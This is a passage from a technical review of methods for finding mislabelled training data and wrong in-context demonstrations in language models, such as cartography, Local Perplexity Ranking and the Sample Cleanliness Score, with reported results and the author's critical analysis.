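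They then ran the detector on the original data. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples and about 15,000 of 500,000 from SNLI, the inference dataset from the second section. Two of the researchers relabelled samples of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, the shares were 76% and 4%. The paper describes samples of 50 from each group but does not explain how the researchers drew 50 flagged examples from WinoGrande's 31.

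The flagged examples were much worse than the rest, but about a quarter to a third of them were fine. The detector probably also misses many bad examples. If the SNLI shares held for the whole dataset, about 11,400 flagged examples and 19,400 unflagged ones would be bad. This estimate is rough because the 4% share for unflagged examples is based on about two examples.

Discarding the whole hard-to-learn region would also remove some of the most useful training data. The table shows accuracy after training on different parts of WinoGrande. WSC is a separate test of similar skills.

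| Training data | WinoGrande | WSC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

The hard-to-learn third of WinoGrande contains more than 13,000 examples, so most of them were presumably difficult but labelled correctly. Training on this third gave better results than training on a random third, and on WSC it gave better results than training on the full dataset.

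### Whether removing hard examples helps

Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, tested cartography as a filter on three Russian datasets. They removed the examples with the lowest confidence, trained a BERT model on the rest, and compared it with one trained after removing equally many random examples. The scores are macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes:

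| Task | Share removed | No filter | Cartography | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in forum posts | 9.3% | 0.935 | 0.926 | 0.924 |
| Whether a sentence is acceptable Russian | 14.5% | 0.664 | 0.644 | 0.630 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 11.0% | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.585 |

Cartography always beat random removal, so it did find examples that were less useful, but it never beat keeping all the examples. The differences may be partly due to chance, because removing 256 of the 2,337 examples at random on the third task lowered the score by 0.059, which seems a lot for 11% of the data.

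In the second dataset, 1,160 of the 1,234 removed examples were labelled "unacceptable", the rarer class. Some of those labels may have been wrong, but a classifier also tends to give a rare label a low probability. Ranking each class separately, as Gui and colleagues recommend, would have prevented this imbalance.

Shevchenko and Bruches also tried confident learning, which trains a model on three quarters of the data and scores the remaining quarter, in rotation, so that no example is scored by a model that has memorised its label. It raised the score on the third task from 0.644 to 0.658, although it removed 35% of the examples. It lowered the score on the other two tasks.

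Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?*, studied the removal of noise from data for predicting whether a sentence is difficult. They labelled every sentence from Wikipedia "complex" and every sentence from Vikidia, an encyclopaedia for children, "simple". This mislabels the simple sentences in Wikipedia and the complex ones in Vikidia. They trained a multilingual BERT classifier with various filters and tested it on sentences they had cleaned by hand. The AUROCs below measure how well the classifier separates complex sentences from simple ones:

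| Training data | No filter | Small loss | Co-teaching | Clusters of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (363,000 sentences) | 0.521 | 0.830 | 0.779 | 0.921 |
| French (2.3 million sentences) | 0.920 | 0.918 | 0.543 | 0.921 |

In each epoch, the small-loss filter selected the 75% of sentences with the lowest loss and trained on those. It flagged the sentences that it left out in all five epochs. The filter in the last column looks for groups of unusual sentence embeddings and doesn't use the loss.

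The English classifier did much better with filtering, but the best filter in the table removed only 0.84% of the sentences. It is hard to see how so few could have kept the unfiltered classifier's AUROC near chance. Complex sentences outnumber simple ones by 15 to 1 in the English data, so the unfiltered classifier may have learned only to call every sentence complex, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. In French, where the unfiltered classifier had learned the task, small-loss filtering made almost no difference and co-teaching ruined the classifier.

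Khallaf and Sharoff also inspected sentences that three methods had all flagged. They found nothing wrong with 92 of 230 English sentences and 78 of 237 French ones. Only 46 English and 62 French sentences had the wrong difficulty label. Broken text was more common than wrong labels. For example, a sentence about the dwarf planet Ceres was missing the figure for its diameter.

### The Noisy Pair Corrector

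The Noisy Pair Corrector applies the small-loss assumption to the mismatched queries and documents from the first section. Zhang and colleagues expect a retriever to learn the correct pairs first and memorise the mismatched ones later. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Warm up the retriever by training it normally on all the pairs, for five or ten epochs depending on the dataset.
2. Score each pair with the formula from the first section. The random documents in it, called easy negatives, are those recorded for other queries in the same batch.
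3. Fit the two bell curves, known as a two-component Gaussian mixture, to the scores and mark the likely noise.
4. Train for one epoch. Pairs that look clean count as correct matches. For the others, the retriever learns from the similarity scores of a teacher, a running average of its own earlier versions.
5. Return to step 2.

In a batch of 512 pairs, the recorded document scores log 512, or 6.24, if the retriever gives it the same weight as each of the other 511 documents. The score is 0.11 if the retriever gives it 90% of the total weight.

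To see how the mixture sets a threshold, suppose the lower curve has a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and 80% of the pairs, while the upper curve has a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 1 and 20% of the pairs. A pair with a score of 2.0 belongs to the lower curve with probability 0.89, so it counts as clean. At 2.5, the probability falls to 0.21, and the pair counts as noise. However, the fit can return two groups even when every pair is correct, and the upper group would then contain only hard pairs.

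Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, after replacing the documents in half of the pairs with unrelated ones. With ordinary training, the model ranked a passage containing the answer among the top 20 results for 55.1% of the test queries. The Noisy Pair Corrector raised this to 81.2%, almost matching the 81.4% achieved by training on only the undamaged pairs. Most of the benefit came from detection, which alone raised the figure from 54.6% to 77.6% on a separate development set. Adding the teacher's corrections raised it to 80.1%.

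Random mismatches are the easiest kind to detect. On the programming questions from the first section, where the errors are real, the method raised the share of queries with the right code in the top three results from 31.2% to 34.4%. This smaller gain is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of those pairs are wrong.

The development-set figure stayed near 80% after one to ten epochs of warm-up but fell to 72.0% after 20, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model memorising noise. It also fell, to 75.2%, when they scored pairs against hard negatives, which are documents that resemble a good answer. A correct document may score only slightly higher than these, so a hard pair would look like a mismatched one.

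All these results come from a retriever's matching score, so they do not show whether a language model's perplexity could find the same mismatches.

### High perplexity in valid prompts

Gonen and colleagues found that prompts with lower perplexity under a language model tend to perform better. With OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a prompt's perplexity and its accuracy was −0.77 on a news-topic task. Accuracy on this task ranged from 40.9% for "What is this piece of news regarding?" to 71.2% for a question asking for the most accurate label.

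The log probability that OPT gave to the right answer, a second measure of performance, correlated negatively with perplexity on seven of eight tasks. On the eighth, film reviews, the correlation was +0.35, so the less predictable prompts tended to do better.

A few garbled prompts with high perplexity and poor results could have produced the negative correlations between perplexity and performance, so Gonen and colleagues inspected the 10% of prompts with the highest perplexity. In their subjective judgement, these were usually valid. On a grammar task, the prompt with the highest perplexity (25.79) was "Is this example correct English usage?" On two tasks, other researchers marked the unreasonable prompts, and the correlations stayed strong without those prompts.

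All of these prompts were paraphrases of sensible questions, so few could have been corrupt. In such a set, high perplexity mostly reflects wording that is less familiar to the model. Gao and colleagues call the part of perplexity that comes from the task "inherent" and try to separate it from the part that a wrong answer adds.

### Which errors do the most harm in fine-tuning

Perplexity finds typing errors more easily than wrong labels, so it matters which of the two does more damage. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (Li and Sen, 2026) compares them in fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a particular task. The study corrupted 20, 30 or 40% of the training examples in one of three ways. It replaced the answer with a wrong one, put typing errors in about 10% of the input's words, or introduced grammatical errors at a rate of about 15%. The results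 at 40%, on clean test data, were:

| Task and measure | Model | Clean | Wrong answers | Typing errors | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| | Llama 2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Question answering (F1) | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| | Llama 2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
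| Translation (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| | Llama 2 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong answers did the most harm in every row, while input errors made little difference and sometimes coincided with better scores. The individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. For example, Llama 2 scored 52.2 on question answering with 30% wrong answers but 73.9 with 40%.

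Removing misspelt inputs before fine-tuning may therefore help little, at least for tasks like these. The harmful examples were ordinary text paired with wrong answers. For question answering and translation, the wrong answer came from an unrelated example, so it was irrelevant to the input and probably easier to detect than a plausible mistake.

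## Finding wrong answers among prompt examples by comparing neighbours

Training on wrong answers harms a model, but a model could in principle ignore wrong answers that appear only in its prompt. Whether it ignores them depends heavily on the task.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models on classification and multiple-choice tasks, usually with 16 demonstrations in the prompt. Replacing every label with one drawn at random from the possible labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. The two models tested with entirely wrong labels still did better than with no demonstrations. Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help mainly by showing which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how to format an answer.

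These averages hide large differences between tasks. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) fits a straight line to the results for each dataset:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of demonstrations with the correct label)

The slope β₁ averaged about 0.3 over 17 datasets, so making half of the labels wrong would lower the score by about 15 points. Slopes ranged from slightly below 0 to 0.815. The highest was for a hate-speech dataset, on which the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J lost as much as 80 points when every label was wrong. Slopes below 0.1 came from tasks the models could hardly do even with correct labels, so some of the apparent robustness is just poor performance.

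A single wrong demonstration can lower accuracy when the model has to work out the task from the prompt. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters puzzles like this: 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13, so what is 6 ? 3? Three of the examples are additions, and the corrupted one is a subtraction. Across these puzzles and a similar task with invented words, one corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy still fell when the prompt contained seven correct demonstrations and one corrupted one.

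When the corrupted demonstration turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model Qwen3-4B followed the corrupted rule in 81% of cases. Only two wrong operators were possible, so choosing between them at random would have matched the corrupted rule about half the time. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) traces similar errors partly to attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Some heads in the late layers copy false answers from earlier demonstrations, and disabling these heads reduced the harm. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) found that errors in later demonstrations lowered performance more than errors in earlier ones.

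Conflicting demonstrations also made Qwen3-4B less certain as it reasoned about the arithmetic puzzles, raising the average entropy of its next-token predictions from 0.095 to 0.116. If the standard deviations that Jiao and colleagues report (0.024 and 0.022) describe the spread between prompts, entropy would distinguish prompts with a conflict from those without one with an AUROC of about 0.74, but it would not show which demonstration is wrong.

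### Wrong demonstrations in text generation

In text generation, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list of labels. Gao and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on six text-generation datasets. NQ and WebQ contain general-knowledge questions, and SQuAD and SciQ contain questions about a short passage. In GeoQuery the model has to write database queries about US geography, and in NL2Bash it has to write shell commands. The researchers corrupted 20, 40 or 60% of the recorded answers in each dataset and then chose demonstrations from the corrupted dataset.

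Irrelevant noise replaces the recorded answer with one from a different task. Relevant noise replaces it with a wrong answer, written by GPT-4, that is related to the question. For the question of when the internet first became available to the public, the recorded answer is "1980s", the irrelevant replacement is "Crude Oil", and the relevant replacement is "2010s".

The model often copied the error. In the SciQ example from the first section, the demonstration question is about the smallest unit of the organ. The test question is about the smallest units of all living organisms, and the answer, cells, is in its passage. Llama-2-7B answered "Cells" after the correct demonstration, but when the demonstration's answer was "Earth" or "tissues", it repeated that answer.

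Irrelevant noise lowered scores more than relevant noise did. TopK, a common method that picks the demonstrations most similar to the test question, averaged 42.6 over the six datasets without noise, 30.1 with 60% relevant noise, and 15.4 with 60% irrelevant noise. Scores are the percentage of exactly matching answers for the four question datasets, and BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference answer, for the two code datasets.

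Adding demonstrations made the noise more harmful. On SciQ with 60% irrelevant noise, TopK scored 40.5 with two demonstrations and 12.9 with eight. At that noise rate, the chance that a prompt contains no wrong answer is 16% with two demonstrations and 0.07% with eight.

Noisy demonstrations can still be better than none. On the two code datasets, Llama-2-7B averaged 7.5 without demonstrations, 10.0 with 60% irrelevant noise and 31.2 with 60% relevant noise. A wrong database query still shows the model that it should write one, which fits the explanation that Min and colleagues give for classification.

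The way demonstrations are chosen may also explain part of the difference between the two studies. Min and colleagues chose theirs at random. When Gao and colleagues tested two classification tasks, label noise barely mattered with random demonstrations but did considerable harm with demonstrations chosen by TopK.

### Inherent and matching perplexity

Gao and colleagues expected wrong answers to raise perplexity because words like "Earth" rarely occur near "cells" and "organ". To test this, they joined each question and its answer into one text and computed the text's perplexity with Llama-2-7B. On all six datasets, pairs with wrong answers tended to have higher perplexity, and relevant noise scored slightly lower than irrelevant noise. However, they call the difference between right and wrong answers marginal, and too small to separate the two well.

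This is a weak basis for using perplexity as a general measure of noise. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) uses noisy demonstrations as a stand-in for data unlike the model's training data, on the hypothesis that such demonstrations have high perplexity. Measurements by Gao and colleagues support the hypothesis on average, but it is little help in judging any one demonstration.

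To explain why the difference is so small, Gao and colleagues split the score into two parts:

perplexity = inherent perplexity + matching perplexity

An example's perplexity can be split into two parts. Inherent perplexity reflects how familiar the model is with the question and its correct answer. Matching perplexity is the amount a wrong answer adds, so it is zero when the answer is correct. This split is presented as conceptual rather than mathematical.

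One can make it exact by working with the average token loss instead. Let x be a question, y its right answer and ỹ a wrong answer with the same number of tokens. Then

L(x, ỹ) = L(x, y) + [ ℓ(ỹ | x) − ℓ(y | x) ] / T

where L is the average loss over the whole pair, ℓ is the total loss of the answer's tokens given the question, and T is the number of tokens in the pair. The first term is the inherent part and the second is the matching part. The matching part can be negative, since a model may find a wrong answer easier to predict than the right one, and it shrinks as the question gets longer.

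Suppose a mathematical question with its right answer has a perplexity of 30. An everyday question has a perplexity of 12 with the right answer and 15 with a wrong one. Any threshold that catches the wrong everyday answer also flags the correct mathematical one. But 15 is unusually high if similar everyday questions score about 12, and 30 is normal among similar mathematical questions. Comparing similar examples thus lowers σ, the natural variation in the first section's model.

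### Local Perplexity Ranking

Gao and colleagues turn this comparison into a method called Local Perplexity Ranking. It assumes that most of the recorded answers are right and that similar examples have similar inherent perplexity. It needs neither training nor a set of examples known to be clean:

1. Choose candidate demonstrations for the test question with any existing method, such as TopK.
2. For each candidate, find the four most similar examples in the dataset, using embeddings from BERT.
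3. Sort these five examples by perplexity, from lowest to highest.
4. Divide the candidate's rank by five. If the result is below 0.5, keep the candidate. Otherwise, replace it with its nearest neighbour among those whose own result is below 0.5.

For example, suppose a candidate has a perplexity of 21 and its neighbours, from nearest to farthest, have perplexities of 24, 15, 17 and 19. The candidate's perplexity is the fourth lowest of the five, which gives 0.8, so the method replaces it. The nearest neighbour ranks fifth and doesn't qualify, so the substitute is the second-nearest, with a perplexity of 15.

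If ranks count from 1, only the two lowest-ranked examples in each group of five can become demonstrations, so the method would replace about three in five candidates even in a dataset without errors. A filter that deletes data would lose most of its clean examples at this 60% false-positive rate, but here a needless replacement does little harm because the substitute resembles the original.

The table shows the scores with TopK, without and with Local Perplexity Ranking (LPR):

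| Dataset | No noise | No noise, LPR | 60% irrelevant | 60% irrelevant, LPR | 60% relevant | 60% relevant, LPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 20.25 | 19.19 | 5.90 | 9.64 | 8.50 | 11.98 |
| WebQ | 30.16 | 29.24 | 8.00 | 14.54 | 18.88 | 21.28 |
| SQuAD | 56.97 | 57.27 | 29.10 | 41.30 | 41.37 | 48.37 |
| SciQ | 68.62 | 70.06 | 29.31 | 48.06 | 49.47 | 56.32 |
| GeoQuery | 44.17 | 43.32 | 9.96 | 24.39 | 34.90 | 37.74 |
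| NL2Bash | 35.71 | 33.92 | 9.95 | 23.47 | 27.48 | 29.49 |

Local Perplexity Ranking helped on every dataset at these noise rates. On average, it recovered 42% of the points lost to irrelevant noise and 33% of those lost to relevant noise. Without noise, it lowered the score on four of the six datasets, by 0.9 to 1.8 points.

Some of the irrelevant noise is unrealistically easy to find. In one GeoQuery example, the recorded answer is "more than 900 million", but the right answer is a database query. A simple format check would catch this without a language model. The results on relevant noise therefore better indicate how well the method would work on a carefully collected dataset.

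Part of the largest gain came from the order of the demonstrations. After making the replacements, Gao and colleagues put the demonstrations most similar to the test question last. Without this step, the SciQ score with 60% irrelevant noise was 41.0 instead of 48.1. On average over the six datasets, the step accounted for only 1.3 of the 11.5 points gained.

### How accurate the ranking is

These scores measure the model's final answers, so they only indirectly show how well perplexity separates right demonstrations from wrong ones. Comparing them with the scores a perfect ranking would achieve gives a rough estimate.

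Suppose each recorded answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and the ranking always puts right answers ahead of wrong ones. The method then picks a wrong answer if all five examples are wrong, and half the time if exactly four are wrong. The share of wrong demonstrations that remain is

p⁵ + ½ × 5p⁴(1 − p)

which is 21% when p is 60%.

The actual method fell well short of this. With 60% irrelevant noise, its average score over the six datasets was 26.9. Without the method, TopK scored 33.8 at 20% noise and 25.1 at 40%, so Local Perplexity Ranking helped about as much as lowering the noise from 60% to 36%. For relevant noise, the same calculation gives 44%. These estimates are rough because they also include the effects of reordering the demonstrations and using slightly less similar ones. Still, they suggest perplexity is moderately good at ranking similar examples,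 and worse when the wrong answers are plausible.

### Ranking the whole pool instead

Gao and colleagues also tested a simpler method that takes the examples with the lowest perplexity from a large pool, such as 100 candidates. The table gives averages over the four question datasets and three ways of choosing candidates: at random, by TopK, and by a method that also favours variety.

| Wrong answers | No ranking | Global ranking | Local ranking |
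|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.49 | 40.74 | 42.97 |
| 20% irrelevant | 35.69 | 39.68 | 40.76 |
| 40% irrelevant | 27.06 | 35.49 | 35.28 |
| 60% irrelevant | 16.94 | 30.17 | 27.86 |
| 20% relevant | 39.52 | 39.99 | 41.83 |
| 40% relevant | 34.78 | 37.85 | 39.12 |
| 60% relevant | 28.98 | 32.63 | 34.31 |

Global ranking did surprisingly well, given how much the perplexities of right and wrong answers overlap. But it only has to find a few correct examples, and the lowest-perplexity examples in a pool of 100 are more likely than average to be correct. Local ranking has fewer examples to choose from. At 60% noise, a group of five has an 8% chance of containing no right answer and a 26% chance of containing only one, which may be why global ranking did better at that level of irrelevant noise.

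On clean data, global ranking was worse than no ranking. It tends to select the examples that are easiest to predict, which may not resemble the test question. According to *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), even a demonstration with the right answer can mislead a model if its input is expressed differently from the test question. Local ranking mostly avoids this by replacing each candidate with a close neighbour.

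It also did better at every level of relevant noise. A plausible wrong answer probably raises perplexity too little to be noticeable among questions of varying difficulty, but the increase may still be noticeable among similar questions.

Local ranking took 0.57 hours on average, compared with 3.05 hours for global ranking. This difference should matter less in practice, because an example's perplexity doesn't depend on the test question. One could score the whole dataset once and reuse the results for every prompt.

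### When the assumptions fail

At 60% noise, most of the answers are already wrong, which violates the first assumption. The method still helps because it needs only one or two right answers in each group of five. Higher noise rates are a harder test. These are the average TopK scores over the four question datasets:

| Share of wrong answers | Irrelevant | Irrelevant, LPR | Relevant | Relevant, LPR |
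|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18.08 | 28.08 | 29.55 | 34.48 |
| 70% | 14.62 | 18.24 | 26.02 | 29.23 |
| 80% | 10.16 | 10.96 | 23.28 | 25.87 |
| 90% | 6.25 | 7.17 | 21.21 | 22.68 |

For irrelevant noise, the gain fell from 10.00 points at 60% noise to 0.92 at 90%. In *Dual Debiasing for Noisy In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, Liang, Ahn and colleagues later tried to correct this weakness.

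A shortage of right answers explains only part of the decline. At 70% noise, a perfect ranking would leave 35% of the demonstrations wrong, but the score with Local Perplexity Ranking was about the same as the score without it at 60% noise. As right answers become rarer, each has to rank ahead of more wrong ones to be chosen, so ranking mistakes probably matter more.

Few real datasets are as noisy as this, but their errors may be less evenly spread. Gao and colleagues corrupted examples at random, so a wrong answer usually had some right ones nearby. An annotator who misunderstands a topic may get a whole group of similar questions wrong. Local Perplexity Ranking might then find no correct substitute among the neighbours, even if 95% of the dataset were right.

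Gao and colleagues tested the second assumption on three sizes of the OPT language model. With 60% irrelevant noise, Local Perplexity Ranking raised the average score from 7.68 to 12.91 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, from 7.01 to 9.02 for the 2.7-billion model, and only from 5.95 to 6.41 for the 1.3-billion model. They suggest that small models cannot measure the similarity between examples precisely, so the neighbours differ in inherent perplexity.

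This explanation is doubtful, because BERT finds the neighbours whichever OPT model is used. The smaller models also had less to gain, but this isn't the whole reason, since the method recovered 33% of the points lost to noise with the largest OPT model and only 6% with the smallest. More likely, the smallest model's perplexities don't reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If so, one could use a larger model's perplexities to choose demonstrations for a small one. Size mattered less among larger models, where the method recovered 44% of the loss with Llama-2-13B and 50% with Mistral-7B.

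For classification tasks, Gao and colleagues replaced the perplexity ranking with a check of whether a candidate has the same label as its neighbours, so the method's success on these tasks is not evidence about perplexity. The same check would not work for most text generation, because free-form answers rarely match word for word.

### Reducing the weight of suspicious demonstrations

A system can also keep a suspicious demonstration and give it less influence. *TraceICL* (2026) does this for prompts that combine images and text. A small language model computes the conditional loss of each demonstration, meaning the average token loss of the answer alone, given its question and image. If cⱼ is the negative of this loss for demonstration j, the weight is

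wⱼ = exp(β·ĉⱼ) / Σ exp(β·ĉᵢ), where ĉⱼ = (cⱼ − mean) / standard deviation

and β controls how sharply the weights differ. The mean and standard deviation come from the demonstrations selected for the prompt.

Suppose four demonstrations have conditional losses of 1.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 3.5, and β is 1. Their weights are then 35%, 29%, 32% and 3%, so the last demonstration has little effect on the answer. A correct but difficult demonstration would get the same low weight, because each demonstration is compared with the others in the prompt, whether or not they are similar. Standardising the scores also exaggerates small differences. If the losses were 1.00, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.25, the weights would be almost the same.

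### Rewriting the labels

If some clean data is available, a model can learn to correct the labels. Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, tested this on three classification tasks: recognising paraphrases (MRPC), rating film reviews on a five-point scale (SST-5) and detecting hate speech in tweets. They corrupted up to half the labels in the data they drew demonstrations from, but kept a clean set equal to 10% of the training data.

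Their simpler methods train a BERT classifier on the clean set. One replaces each label with the classifier's prediction, and another drops demonstrations whose labels the classifier gives a low probability. Others put the least credible demonstrations first, where they should have less influence, or write "high" or "low" confidence beside each label.

Their main method, rectification, further trains a version of GPT-2 on sets of ten demonstrations with deliberately corrupted labels. The model reads all ten together and writes a corrected list of labels. Averaged over the noise rates, this raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B's answers from 72.0% to 77.2% on paraphrases, from 47.2% to 49.5% on film reviews and from 63.7% to 70.2% on hate speech.

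Processing the demonstrations together seems to help. On the paraphrase task with half of the labels wrong, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo was 76.2% accurate when rectification processed all ten demonstrations at once, and 72.1% when it processed two at a time. Local Perplexity Ranking also evaluates an example by comparing it with others, but using only their perplexities, whereas GPT-2 can use the inputs and labels themselves.

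Rewriting can also introduce errors. The table shows the percentage of labels that were right after rectification:

| Labels corrupted | Right before | MRPC | SST-5 | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90.3 | 67.3 | 95.1 |
| 30% | 70 | 86.1 | 65.2 | 94.8 |
| 50% | 50 | 83.8 | 62.4 | 94.1 |

On film reviews, rectification raised the share of wrong labels from 10% to about a third. It reduced the number of wrong labels only once the noise rate reached somewhere between 30 and 40%. The model's answers still improved on average over all the noise rates, perhaps because many of the new errors were between neighbouring ratings such as "good" and "great".

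Kang and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed set of labels. Correcting a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question would require a model that could produce the right one. Local Perplexity Ranking only has to find a similar question whose recorded answer looks more credible.

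## Correcting the score for familiar answers and unfamiliar topics

Local Perplexity Ranking scores a question and its answer together, so a wrong answer can have little effect on the score when the question is long. The conditional loss avoids this by covering only the answer, but when Liang and colleagues computed it for NQ, the values for right and wrong answers still overlapped heavily.

They blame two biases. A language model gives common phrases a fairly high probability after almost any question, so a familiar wrong answer can have a low loss. It also predicts text on some topics better than on others, so a right answer on an obscure topic can have a high loss.

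### Dividing by the loss without the question

Researchers already knew about the bias towards familiar answers from multiple-choice tests. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but if the right option is written as "U.S. of A.", it gives "Canada" the higher probability because "Canada" is a much more common string.

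They correct for this with pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the question x raises the log probability of the answer y:

log P(y | x) − log P(y)

With the largest GPT-3, this correction raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, to 58.0%, up from 43.8% when choosing the option with the lowest conditional loss. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the right continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 53.5%. The corrected score also leaves out the division by length, which may explain part of that fall.

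Liang and colleagues divide the losses instead of subtracting them:

r(x, y) = L(y | x) / L(y)

Here L(y | x) is the conditional loss and L(y) is the average token loss of the answer without the question. If "New York" has a loss of 2.4 after a question and 3.2 without it, the loss ratio is 0.75. A ratio below 1 means the question makes the answer easier to predict.

The ratio and the difference agree on whether the question helps, but they can rank examples differently. Suppose the question lowers one answer's loss from 5 to 4 and another's from 1 to 0.5. The second answer has the lower ratio (0.5 against 0.8), but the first has the larger difference (1 against 0.5). *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) uses the difference to measure how hard an example is for a model. It notes that the difference can be negative even when the model predicts the label correctly,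 so a negative difference does not prove the label is wrong.

Both versions need the answer's probability without the question, which is hard to estimate. Holtzman and colleagues found that such estimates "vary wildly" because GPT-2 and GPT-3 never learned to predict isolated fragments of documents, so they put a short neutral string such as "the answer is:" before the answer. Liang and colleagues put nothing before it, so for a one-token answer the denominator is the model's probability that a text begins with that token.

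### Differences between topics

Liang and colleagues tested the loss ratio across topics by having GPT-4 sort the NQ questions into groups such as dates, people and sports teams. Within each topic they show, the ratio separated right answers from wrong ones well, but ratios were not always comparable between topics. Under the model Gemma-2b, right answers about dates had clearly higher ratios than right answers about sports teams, and many of the correct dates overlapped with wrong answers about sports teams. A single threshold would therefore flag many correct dates. Under GPT-Neo-2.7B, music bands and numbers had the same problem, while dates and people were comparable.

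Their remedy is to measure what a wrong answer to the same question would score. The full method has six steps:

1. Compute the loss ratio r of each recorded answer.
2. Pair the question with 50 substitute answers, drawn at random from the same dataset or from other datasets, and compute the loss ratio of each. To save computation, every question in a dataset gets the same 50 substitutes.
3. Average the 50 ratios. Call the result Φ.
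4. Divide Φ by r to get the Sample Cleanliness Score. A high score suggests a right answer.
5. Fit a two-component Gaussian mixture to all the scores, as the Noisy Pair Corrector does, and flag the examples that more probably belong to the component with the lower mean.
6. Delete the flagged examples and choose demonstrations from the rest.

This example uses two recorded answers with invented losses. The first, "1887", is the right answer to a question about when a small-town newspaper first appeared. The second, "New York", is a wrong answer to a question about which city hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics.

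| | "1887" (right) | "New York" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional loss | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Loss without the question | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Loss ratio r | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Average ratio of the substitutes, Φ | 1.60 | 0.90 |
| Sample Cleanliness Score | 2.0 | 1.2 |

"New York" scores much better than "1887" on conditional loss. Dividing by the loss without the question nearly removes the difference, and dividing Φ by the result puts the right answer, "1887", ahead. Φ is well above 1 here because few of the substitutes are years, so the newspaper question makes most of them harder to predict.

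Local Perplexity Ranking compares an example with similar questions, whose recorded answers may also be wrong. The Sample Cleanliness Score uses random substitute answers, which are almost certain to be wrong, so it does not depend on most of the dataset being right. This is its main advantage when noise is high.

However, the substitutes only show how an unrelated answer scores. Even if the model has learned nothing about the newspaper, it can predict from the question that the answer is a year, so "1878" would get about the same score as "1887". For obscure topics, the method can probably detect a football club given in place of a year, but not an incorrect year.

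The substitutes also closely resemble irrelevant noise, since both are answers to other questions. An irrelevant answer should therefore have a ratio near Φ and a score near 1 almost by construction, so relevant noise is the better test of the score.

### Detection and task accuracy

On NQ with 40% relevant noise, the Sample Cleanliness Score raised the AUROC for finding wrong answers above that of the raw conditional loss by the following amounts:

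| Scoring model | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.216 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.148 |
| Gemma-2b | 0.140 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.118 |

These are large gains, but Liang and colleagues do not report the AUROCs. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the raw loss's AUROC was at most 0.784 with GPT-Neo-1.3B and 0.852 with Llama-2-7B. The smallest model may have gained the most because it started lowest.

The next table shows how accurate Llama-2-7B's answers were when 80% of the recorded answers were wrong and TopK chose the demonstrations:

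| Dataset | No noise, no filter | Irrelevant, no filter | Irrelevant, filtered | Relevant, no filter | Relevant, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 17.40 | 5.33 | 15.40 | 7.33 | 13.80 |
| WebQ | 44.11 | 7.09 | 29.29 | 14.48 | 26.30 |
| SciQ | 74.14 | 18.56 | 75.34 | 48.22 | 74.71 |
| SQuAD | 34.47 | 17.63 | 36.37 | 26.03 | 35.83 |

The gain on SciQ with irrelevant noise is 56.78 points. Deleting 80% of the examples at random gave only 20.75 in the same setting, so the benefit comes from which examples the filter deletes. The paper's text gives the gain as 37.94, which is the figure for 60% noise.

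SciQ and SQuAD recovered completely, while WebQ recovered only about 40% of its loss with relevant noise and 60% with irrelevant noise. One reason may be that WebQ depends more on similar demonstrations. Without noise, TopK scored 44.11 on WebQ and random demonstrations scored 22.64, whereas on SciQ random demonstrations did slightly better than TopK. WebQ has only 1,261 examples, and with 80% noise only about 250 have correct answers, so even a perfect filter would leave TopK with few examples to choose from.

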